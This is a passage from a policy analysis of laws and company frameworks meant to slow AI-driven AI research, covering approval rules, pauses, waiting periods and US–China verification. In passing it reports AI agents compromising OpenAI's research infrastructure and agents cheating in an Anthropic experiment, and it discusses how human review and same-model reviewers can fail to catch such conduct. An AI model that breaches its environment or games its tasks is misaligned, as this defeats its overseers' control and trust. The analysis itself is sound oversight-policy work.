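Even the total ban could miss some of the work. Anthropic divides making a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). If a court used the same division, a ban on AI in "AI research" would miss the first three kinds of work in the table. To cover those too, the ban would have to say "research and development", as Sanders and Casar do in their list of warning signs, but it would then also prohibit a researcher from asking a chatbot to explain an error message.

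Khanna's bill could be almost as broad as a total ban or cover almost nothing, depending on how "recursive AI" is read. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the bill as a temporary ban on "recursive AI", which is no clearer than the summary. A broad reading would cover even AlphaEvolve's small speed-up of Gemini's training, because Gemini models were improving the process that makes Gemini models. The narrowest reading would cover only a model changing its own weights, so a system that trained a separate successor would be legal, which is surely not what Khanna intends. A court would probably look for something in between, such as a ban on models developing their successors without people, which would still allow the first five kinds of work.

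The Sanders–Casar pause would restrict models by size, which is a poor guide to how much of the research AI did. It would forbid building a large model even if people did all the work, but it would permit some of the most automated AI research published so far. In Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, agents designed every experiment themselves, and the larger of the two models they trained had only about four billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model that size would need over 400 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations. Developers normally use far fewer for such a small model. The pause would also permit a small model to train its successor from start to finish, which Clark thinks may happen soon.

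Developers also test ideas on small models before using them in large ones, and it is unclear whether this counts as work on the large models. If it does, the pause would stop most research at frontier developers. If it doesn't, they could collect improvements during the pause and apply them all afterwards. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This suggests that he wants work on small models to continue, but it doesn't settle what companies may use them for.

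### The intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI defines its intern as a system that works under human direction, so an approval rule would allow it almost by definition. The Beijing scientists would require human assistance as well as approval. OpenAI reports that agents finished some of the longer tasks without any intervention, and it is unclear whether a person asking for the work counts as assistance. The same question applies to the about 12 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes that did not need a person to steer or contribute. An approval rule would allow those changes if someone approved them at the end.

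The automated researcher is harder to judge because OpenAI has not specified how much supervision it will have. If the rule required only some human approval, a manager could satisfy it by approving a six-month project and then reading the final report. If the rule required approval of each experiment, OpenAI could still build the system but would lose much of the benefit of letting it run whole projects.

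Khanna's bill would probably cover OpenAI's automated researcher. OpenAI wants it to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements", which is close to the ordinary meaning of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The bill probably wouldn't cover the intern yet. OpenAI says that agents doing several days' worth of research is not RSI, and a court might well accept this as long as people choose and direct the tasks. But OpenAI also presents its statistics on agents as a snapshot of its progress toward RSI, and a regulator who wanted to stop the company earlier could cite that as evidence.

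Even if Congress passed Khanna's bill in 2027, the new agency that Stan describes might not be ready to consider applications by March 2028, in which case OpenAI's automated researcher would be illegal by default, however safe it was.

The Sanders–Casar pause would probably leave the intern legal, because it already exists and the pause covers development, but the intern's main use, helping to develop new frontier models, would have to stop. The pause might not cover the researcher if OpenAI could build it without another large training run, perhaps by giving an existing model better tools and more computing power. Sanders and Casar describe their target as "advanced AI development", and it is unclear whether better tools for an existing model would count.

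The bill's list of warning signs would probably cover OpenAI's automated researcher anyway. A system that carries out AI research projects by itself plainly automates AI research, so OpenAI could not have it even for internal use, and presumably not even after the pause ended. OpenAI's automated intern might be illegal too, depending on how much acceleration counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Another warning sign is a system's ability to modify its own functions, which an agent that edits its own tools and instructions arguably already has.

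### Can human approval keep up?

Under an approval rule, a company could try to keep all its agents working by having someone approve everything they do. Anthropic already works somewhat like this, since engineers direct Claude and review the code it writes. But human review is already a bottleneck at the company, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight hours.

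At OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, if everyone in its research organisation did nothing but check the agents' work, each eight hours of agent time would get about 2.6 hours of human attention, which is enough for a serious review. At 30 agent-workdays per human workday, that would fall to 16 minutes, and at 100 to about 5. The ratio has been rising fast, so review time may shrink quickly.

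These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because people can check some work much faster than they could do it. Claude had reliably reproduced the crash in Anthropic's training jobs, so an engineer could reasonably approve its fix in minutes. Approving each setting that Claude tried along the way would have taken much longer and added little safety. Training data is harder to check. Someone who generates a thousand reinforcement learning environments with AI presumably cannot inspect each one closely, and a subtle flaw in one might teach a model to cheat. A hurried reviewer is most likely to miss unexpected problems, such as the agents' cheating in the weak-to-strong project.

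Anthropic's automated reviewer takes over some of the checking. A person might still give the final approval the law requires, but would rely on a copy of the model that wrote the code to explain what the code does. The tool is useful because it can catch bugs that people missed. But two copies of one model may share blind spots, and the second copy would be a poor safeguard if the problem were the model's values.

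Some of Anthropic's employees already find it hard to keep track of their own work. One had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. It takes this as a sign that Claude's code works, and that is probably the main reason for the decline. But an inspector who saw only the decline could not tell whether the code had improved or staff were supervising Claude less carefully.

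The effect of an approval rule therefore depends on what counts as approval. If a signature is enough, the rule would stop none of the first five kinds of work, and a company might try to make the sixth legal by having someone sign off on each new generation. If the approver has to understand the change, agents could work only as fast as people could follow them. That would perhaps be the strictest rule short of a total ban, and companies would have to leave many of their agents idle.

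A law would need some way to test whether people understand the changes they approve. Inspectors could ask people to explain those changes. They could also insert faulty changes and count how many were approved, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Khanna's agency could introduce such tests, because it would set standards for human control. It might also require fewer approvals, with a more careful review for each. Decisions to start a large training run, let a new model work on research or change the systems that monitor agents matter more than a typical code change, and there are few enough of them for people to examine each one properly.

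### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

Much of the argument about what a ban would do is guesswork, but OpenAI restricted its own research in July and August 2026 and published some data on the results. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated software environments where a model learning to program by reinforcement learning can run its code.

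OpenAI later restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows for the new environment. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen the security of its research environments, stage attacks on them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Some research resumed under tighter controls, while other work stayed paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, among OpenAI's newest, went to runs meant to test the safety and security improvements.

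On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra, requiring researchers to run it in higher-security environments because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

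These percentages are enough to work out roughly how large the Astra work was. Let $A$ be the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models just before the new restrictions, and $O$ the GPUs allocated to all other models in the same data. The increase for other models made up 85 percent of the decrease for Astra, so

$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

and $O$ is about $2.9A$. Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI's researchers also mentioned finding other uses for computing power that the new rules had freed. The company concludes that when controls restrict one use of computing power, it will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" in research.

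The July and August restrictions had different effects, probably because of what they covered. Reinforcement learning on many models depended on the container service, so the July shutdown reduced this kind of training overall. The August restrictions applied to one class of models, and researchers moved most of the computing power to other models. A ban on one model or method may likewise redirect research more than reduce it, unless the method has no good substitute.

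If the Sanders–Casar pause permitted small experiments, companies could substitute them for large training runs. A company with enough computing power for one training run of $10^{26}$ operations could instead do a hundred runs of $10^{24}$ and look for better algorithms. If a law banned models above some level of research ability, the company could run its agents on a model just below that level. A cap on all research computing would make such substitutions harder.

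Redirecting research can still be useful. OpenAI wanted to keep a model with possibly dangerous hacking abilities out of environments that were not secure enough for it, and moving the work to other models did not defeat that purpose. Redirection does less for people who want to slow AI research in general, but it can still slow progress even if the number of GPUs stays the same. Researchers presumably wanted to use those GPUs for Astra because they thought that was the best use of them, so their second choice was probably worth less.

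The data also have other possible explanations. Much of the Astra work before 7 August consisted of testing safety and security improvements, and part of the 59.2 percent fall may have happened because those tests finished. Some of the increase for other models may have come from teams restarting their workflows after the July shutdown. OpenAI fairly describes the pattern as consistent with substitution, but one week of data from some of its reinforcement learning workloads can't support a much stronger claim.

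A long ban could also have quite different effects from these restrictions, which OpenAI imposed on itself and could change. In the short term, a company will look for other uses for the GPUs it already owns, but if it faced a ban lasting years, it might rent them to customers, buy fewer of them or move research abroad. OpenAI's data can't show how its competitors would respond to a law that applied to everyone. The data also concern model training, so they don't measure how much research would slow if people had to take back the work that agents now do. OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion, because it may face bans and would benefit if lawmakers believed that bans merely move computing power around.

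### An exemption for safety research

OpenAI kept testing its safety measures while it restricted other work, and a law could similarly exempt safety research. The main argument for an exemption is that a ban might otherwise stop the research needed to make AI safe enough for the ban to end. OpenAI hopes its automated researcher will do some of that research, and a total ban would have made Anthropic's weak-to-strong project illegal. But the skills used in safety research also improve capabilities. An agent that finds a better way to train a strong model on unreliable labels has also found a better way to train models in general, and a company could honestly describe much of its research as safety work. Exempting anything with a safety purpose would therefore probably defeat the ban. Some people who work on safety seem willing to do without an exemption. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe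 Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, supports the Sanders–Casar bill, and the sponsors' summary of the bill mentions no such exemption. A narrow exemption seems better than a broad one or none. A regulator could approve individual projects on small models, require the company to publish the results, and forbid it to use the agents for anything else. This would still exclude some valuable work, because methods that succeed on small models can fail on large ones.

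## Could one company or one country stop alone?

Any AI company could stop automating its research immediately, but its rivals would probably continue, so the main results would be a short delay and a new leader. A government could stop all of its own companies at once, but it would face the same problem with other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published what they would do if AI began to automate AI research, and none has firmly promised to stop alone.

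### What the safety frameworks require

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all count the ability to do AI research as a trigger, but their thresholds and the consequences of crossing them differ a lot.

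OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further than any other company's written policy. It sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would conclude this either from a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or from producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

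A fivefold speed-up would be very hard to reach because, by Amdahl's law, AI would have to do at least 80 percent of OpenAI's work instantly. The test of pace would also come late. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, and at that rate about three new generations would arrive during the three months of confirmation.

OpenAI's public goals lead towards both thresholds. The research intern it announced in September 2026 sounds much like the assistant in the High threshold, and a "fully automated AI researcher" sounds like the Critical one. OpenAI could reply that its researcher will work under supervision or need not be superhuman, and nobody outside the company could easily prove it wrong. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, says the company has not defined "superhuman research-scientist". It also notes that in OpenAI's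 safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated.

OpenAI's framework also prescribes a "halt" when a model reaches Critical ability in cybersecurity, and the company has already had to apply that rule once. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the resulting restrictions on Astra on 7 August. The company paused only the work that did not yet meet its new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted that run on 28 August. By 22 September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

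This may well comply with the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. The episode is also good evidence that a leading company will slow down without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. But less than seven weeks passed between the warning and the release. If a model crossed the self-improvement threshold, OpenAI might again write a standard, meet it and continue its work.

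Google makes no comparable promise to halt. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an "acceleration" level, which a model reaches when Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Before releasing such a model or using it internally in high-risk ways, Google must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can keep developing the model without a safety case as long as its security is adequate, and it may judge its security adequate because it matches what other companies use for similar models.

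Google DeepMind's October finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration" presumably kept Gemini 4 Argon below the acceleration level. The framework gives no number for "substantially", so the company has some freedom to decide when a model reaches that level.

Anthropic has changed its threshold more than once. Until February 2026, its lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees,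 because Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including that threshold. A model would meet the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, which is harder than doubling its researchers' output. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary, adds that a model able to replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also have met the threshold in the April version. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and the latest version took effect on 8 July.

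A doubling is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, and METR's November estimate that the pace had roughly doubled suggests that Anthropic may be near it. However, that estimate was for well-specified tasks, which are only part of what the threshold covers. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and put the model well below its human researchers. This is a little hard to reconcile with Amodei's September statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Both could be true if models that are much worse than people at research still speed it up a great deal.

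The threshold matters less than it used to because Anthropic would have to do less after crossing it. Under the February policy, the company would pursue the relevant items on a published list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Before February, Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause, alone if necessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows that the commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever another developer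 was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

The February policy removed the promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that a developer whose model can greatly speed up AI research should give a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models that it uses only internally.

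Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that if it slowed down to build safeguards and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy had discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later partly accepted it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Still, they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, while a report that finds an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead anyway would get much less attention. They also argue that a company that believes the problem is collective should push harder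 for regulation.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but below the threshold. If he is right, the frameworks roughly indicate how worried a company will be but are poor predictors of whether it will stop.

In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause. It went further in its June essay, writing that if there were a way to verify a slowdown, it would expect to slow or temporarily pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It also promised to help build the systems needed for verification.

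Critics had reason to be suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that the essay came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". The promise is also easy to make, because Anthropic won't have to keep it until somebody has built the verification. But the condition is reasonable if the argument from competition is correct, and the work on verification would be useful whatever Anthropic's motives.

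OpenAI's most general promise is to slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable, and OpenAI would decide what is acceptable. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Almost none of this is legally binding. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) says its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, so it is unclear whether California could enforce the promise to halt. Both companies can also revise their policies.

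| Source | Trigger | What the company would do | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | AI help equal to an extra mid-career engineer per researcher | Tighten security | Revocable |
| OpenAI's framework | Fully automated AI research | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | Revocable; OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them |
| OpenAI's general statement | Unacceptable risk | Slow down or stop | At OpenAI's discretion |
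| Google's framework | AI progress substantially above historical rates, or full automation of a research team | Tighten security; make a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Revocable; development can continue |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Safeguards not ready for the next level of capability | Pause | Withdrawn; always had an escape clause |
| Anthropic's policy, February and April 2026 | AI doubles the 2018–2024 pace of progress | Pursue its own safety goals | Goals not binding; policy revised since |
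| Anthropic's June 2026 essay | Other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | "Expects" to do the same | Conditional |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes safe AI is possible | Stop | Statement of intent |

To use its exception for rivals, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to admit publicly that it was adjusting its own safeguards, keep them stricter than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions would probably prevent a quick collapse in standards, but they would not prevent a gradual one, in which each company stays slightly more careful than the least careful one.

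### How much a lone stop would achieve

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

Suppose that the leader is $L$ months ahead of its nearest rival and slows to a fraction $r$ of its old pace, while the rival continues as before. Measure progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from the leader's current position. After $t$ months the leader has reached $rt$ and the rival has reached $t - L$. The rival catches up when

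$$rt = t - L, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{L}{1 - r}$$

Without the slowdown, the leader would have reached $t$ by then, so the frontier is $(1-r)t = L$ months behind schedule. The delay equals the lead, however the leader spreads it out. A company eight months ahead would delay the frontier by eight months whether it stopped completely for eight months or worked at half speed for sixteen.

That delay has some value, but a single company's lead over its nearest competitor is probably small. The calculation also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader. If rivals copy much of their work from the leader's papers and products, they would slow down too, and the delay would be longer. If the leader's researchers and investors moved to the rivals, the delay would be shorter.

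Anthropic's worry about losing its ability to do safety research is less convincing. Amodei himself calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. A company that stopped training stronger models could study its existing ones for years. However, its results might apply less and less to what its rivals were building, and it would need to keep earning enough to pay for the work.

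A pause might also achieve more than the delay if it persuaded others. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a story posted on the forum LessWrong, imagines that Anthropic pauses alone and that several influential countries respond almost immediately with a joint statement. One reader replied that the company in the story offers no evidence for its decision, and that he would think the decision irrational without any. This criticism seems fair, and it suggests that a serious pause would need evidence. If a company stopped and published the alarming test results behind its decision, it would be much harder to dismiss as being in commercial trouble.

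What an agreement needs also depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer a general pause to a race and continues only because it fears that the others will, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable verification might be enough. If each would most like to continue while the others pause, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement also needs penalties for cheating. Anthropic's promise to join a verified pause fits an assurance game, but its warning that whoever secretly continues "could inherit the lead" fits a prisoner's dilemma. To work, an agreement should probably assume a prisoner's dilemma.

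Some campaigners for a ban agree that stopping alone would fail. Alex Amadori, who works at ControlAI, argues in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that restrictions on powerful AI must be global and must cover its development, not just its deployment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a general stop is possible and who should go first.

An American law could solve part of the problem by binding OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, so that none of them would fall behind the other two. A law might even be necessary, because competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. But the law would not stop Chinese companies.

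### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wants to slow development instead. The companies would slow down first, then democratic countries together, then a wider group that includes China, under an agreement.

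His reasons count against some pauses much more than others. The fear of authoritarian states applies to a pause by democracies alone, but hardly to one that China verifiably joins. The benefits of AI are a strong reason not to stop forever. Most of them would still be available after a two-year pause, although the delay would harm people who needed a treatment in the meantime. His statement also seems to conflict with Anthropic's June essay, which argued that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The two are consistent if Anthropic wants the option and hopes never to use it.

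Lifland and the AI Futures Project would start with a full pause. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down.

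Whether a company or country could stop alone depends mainly on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than the American lead. The calculation above applies to countries as well as companies, so if Lifland is right, no American slowdown can be long enough without China's cooperation. If Amodei is right, an American slowdown could be long enough if the lead is also a year or two. If the lead is only some months, even his plan would need Chinese cooperation or a way to lengthen the lead. This is presumably one reason he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips.

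Lifland's plan has the advantage of limiting how much the United States could lose. If talks failed after six months, the country would have lost up to six months of its lead and could resume, though that would be a serious loss if the lead was only seven months. The plan also needs somebody to decide when talks have failed. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to keep negotiating without ever refusing a deal, while an American government under pressure from its companies might give up too soon. Announcing a deadline at the start would help with both problems.

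Amodei's plan would probably also reduce the American lead, because companies and democratic countries would slow down before any agreement with China. The lead would shrink more gradually than under a pause, since development would continue, but the plan would also be a weaker signal to China that the United States wants a slowdown. China has little reason to believe this while American companies publicly aim to automate their research, and a US pause is one of the few things that might convince it.

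### Would China stop?

The strongest Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. China isn't currently leading AI development, but it is close enough to make a long American pause risky. The gap in what the laboratories can do may be somewhat wider, because American companies use some models internally before releasing them. However, Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, and an American ban could not recall them.

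Evidence of what China would accept is thin and mostly indirect. The Beijing statement of 2024 shows that Chinese researchers are familiar with the idea of a red line against self-improvement. Fudan University has published an account of Anthropic's June proposal that draws attention to the proposal's strict limitations. But scientists and universities cannot commit the Chinese government or China's AI companies, and the companies are the ones that would have to stop. Some milder forms of self-improvement, such as AI-written code for Huawei's chips, are already used for Chinese hardware.

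The two governments are talking about AI. In September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged officials to use that month's dialogue on AI to explore a slowdown. It suggested starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

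A hotline could make accidents less dangerous and give officials practice in sharing uncomfortable information, though it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed within months to ban most nuclear tests, which each could largely detect from a distance. But they did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972.

The reader who criticised the LessWrong story suspected that China mostly doesn't believe in existential risk from AI and mainly wants relief from American export controls. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the US could conceivably offer China chips in exchange for limits on how China uses them. But the controls also help to preserve the American lead, so easing them would weaken Lifland's fallback of slowly resuming while staying ahead.

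The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the view, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like AGI will gain a decisive advantage. A government that holds this view will find it very hard to pause, though it would have less to fear from a pause if the advantage turned out to be gradual or temporary. The prospect of full RSI probably makes agreement harder, since it is the main reason to expect that a lead of a few months could become permanent.

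### Training runs and missile silos

Anthropic argues that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A silo is a large, fixed structure with one purpose, so a satellite photograph of one is evidence in itself. A data centre is also large and visible, but looks the same from the outside whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The chips, electricity and data needed for a training run also have legal uses.

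Smaller training runs are easier to hide. If an H100 performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice, 1,000 of them could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run of $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations in about three months. A state could probably conceal that many chips, or hide them among chips doing ordinary work. A run of $10^{26}$ operations in the same time would need about 25,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. So Anthropic's comparison is most worrying for small runs, and for research into better algorithms, which would make small runs more powerful.

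Detecting a violation is also a lower standard than verifying that there hasn't been one. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, met the higher standard, but Anthropic points out that the technology and trust behind such arrangements took decades to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the lack of time for such work as one of the main obstacles to controlling AI as countries have controlled weapons.

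People are working on methods that might shorten the process. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that CAISI and industry build prototypes of verification technology, test them on real hardware and construct one data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's consent. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, would help at home and could become a model for inspections abroad. Both China and the United States would have to accept similar access.

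Even if verification were perfect, an agreement would still have to settle three things that Anthropic lists: what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. The companies' own frameworks show how hard each of these is. A trigger based on what AI can do is difficult to check. Anthropic had to rely on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether a model had reached such a trigger, and OpenAI's test of pace would take months to confirm. A fixed date or a limit on computing power would be cruder but much easier to check, which is why MIRI's draft treaty uses computing power.

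The condition for ending the pause needs equal care. If it is too vague, the country that is ahead will claim that it has been met, and the country that is falling behind will disagree. OpenAI's halt ends when the company has specified adequate safeguards, but a rival government would never accept OpenAI's word on that. A pause with no end condition might be simpler to negotiate but harder to sustain, because each side would know it could leave only by breaking the agreement.

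Neither the United States nor China would let the other be the judge of safety. A joint body could do it, but its experts would need to see the strongest models and the methods behind them, which both countries regard as secrets. They would also need to know how much evidence of safety is enough, which no developer can yet say about its own models.

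## Would a speed limit work instead of a ban?

A speed limit would slow AI-driven research but would still let companies legally pursue their goals, including OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher. The two main kinds are a waiting period, which keeps a new model out of AI research for a set time, and a research compute cap, which limits how much computing power a company may use for that research. Forecasters who have modelled the currently proposed waiting periods expect them to delay full automation of AI research by two weeks to two months. A strict cap might delay it by about a year.

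### Amodei's outline for legislation

The waiting period that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 is the fourth of his five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of a newsletter on the technology business, notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Under the other four principles:

- companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
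- government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use;
- outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do;
- models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants all this to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but dislikes much of the rest.

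The waiting period would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Older models could still write code, run experiments and grade data during the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Control rods can also stop the reactor completely, so the comparison fits the agency's power to extend the wait better than it fits the initial period.

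### Anthropic's voluntary delays

Anthropic has begun a much shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work immediately. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait, and that he thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

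Anthropic also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Parekh, that pause will last until the company's classifiers for catching misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leads, are now following.

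The transfers could slow research more than the 14 days do, because experienced researchers are scarce, but their effect is hard to estimate. The pause in releases may not slow research at all, because chips that would have served customers of a new model can run experiments instead. Investors seem to have expected these measures to cost little, since Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

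### Why a wait delays less than it seems to

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calculated the most time the 14-day wait could gain. He assumed that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 90 days, Amodei's upper figure, would add 540 days, or about a year and a half.

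The real delay would be smaller because research goes on with the previous model. Suppose that research runs at speed $v_0$ with the old model and $v_1$ with the new one. In a wait of $w$ days, the company gets through work that would have taken $w v_0/v_1$ days with the new model. The wait therefore costs it

$$D = w\left(1 - \frac{v_0}{v_1}\right)$$

If the new model would make research 25 percent faster, a 90-day wait sets research back by 18 days, and six such waits set it back by 108. If the new model would double the speed, each wait sets research back by 45 days, and all six by 270. For six 14-day waits, the totals are about 17 and 42 days. The delay would reach the full 84 or 540 days only if $v_0$ were zero, meaning that neither the company's researchers nor its older models did any work during the waits.

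The formula assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready. If new models arrive faster than that, the company falls several versions behind its best model and loses more time. Either way, a wait delays research only a little when new models barely speed it up, and the delay grows as the speedup from each model grows. This is useful in a speed limit because people are worried about large speedups.

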